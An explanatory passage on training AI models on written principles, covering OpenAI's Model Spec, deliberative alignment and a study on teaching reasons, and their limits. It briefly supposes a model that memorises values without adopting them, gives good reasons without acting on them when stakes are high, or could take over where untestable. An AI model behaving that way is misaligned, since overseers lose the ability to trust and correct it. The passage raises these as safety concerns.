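OpenAI has also trained models on written principles. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explains the reasons for many of its rules. Deliberative alignment, a method the company published in December 2024, teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers.

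Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorise the constitution without adopting its values. They also arrived at their advice after trying many sets of training data, so their result is better evidence that training on reasons can generalise than that it usually will.

Teaching reasons requires a model that understands human values well enough to explain them, as current language models do. It also depends on the written principles, which, like any specification, can leave out cases nobody foresaw. A model might also learn to give good reasons without acting on them when more is at stake. Skade points out that nobody can safely test a system in circumstances where it could take over, because a failure there could be permanent. Designers have to predict what it would do there from how it behaves when they can still correct it.
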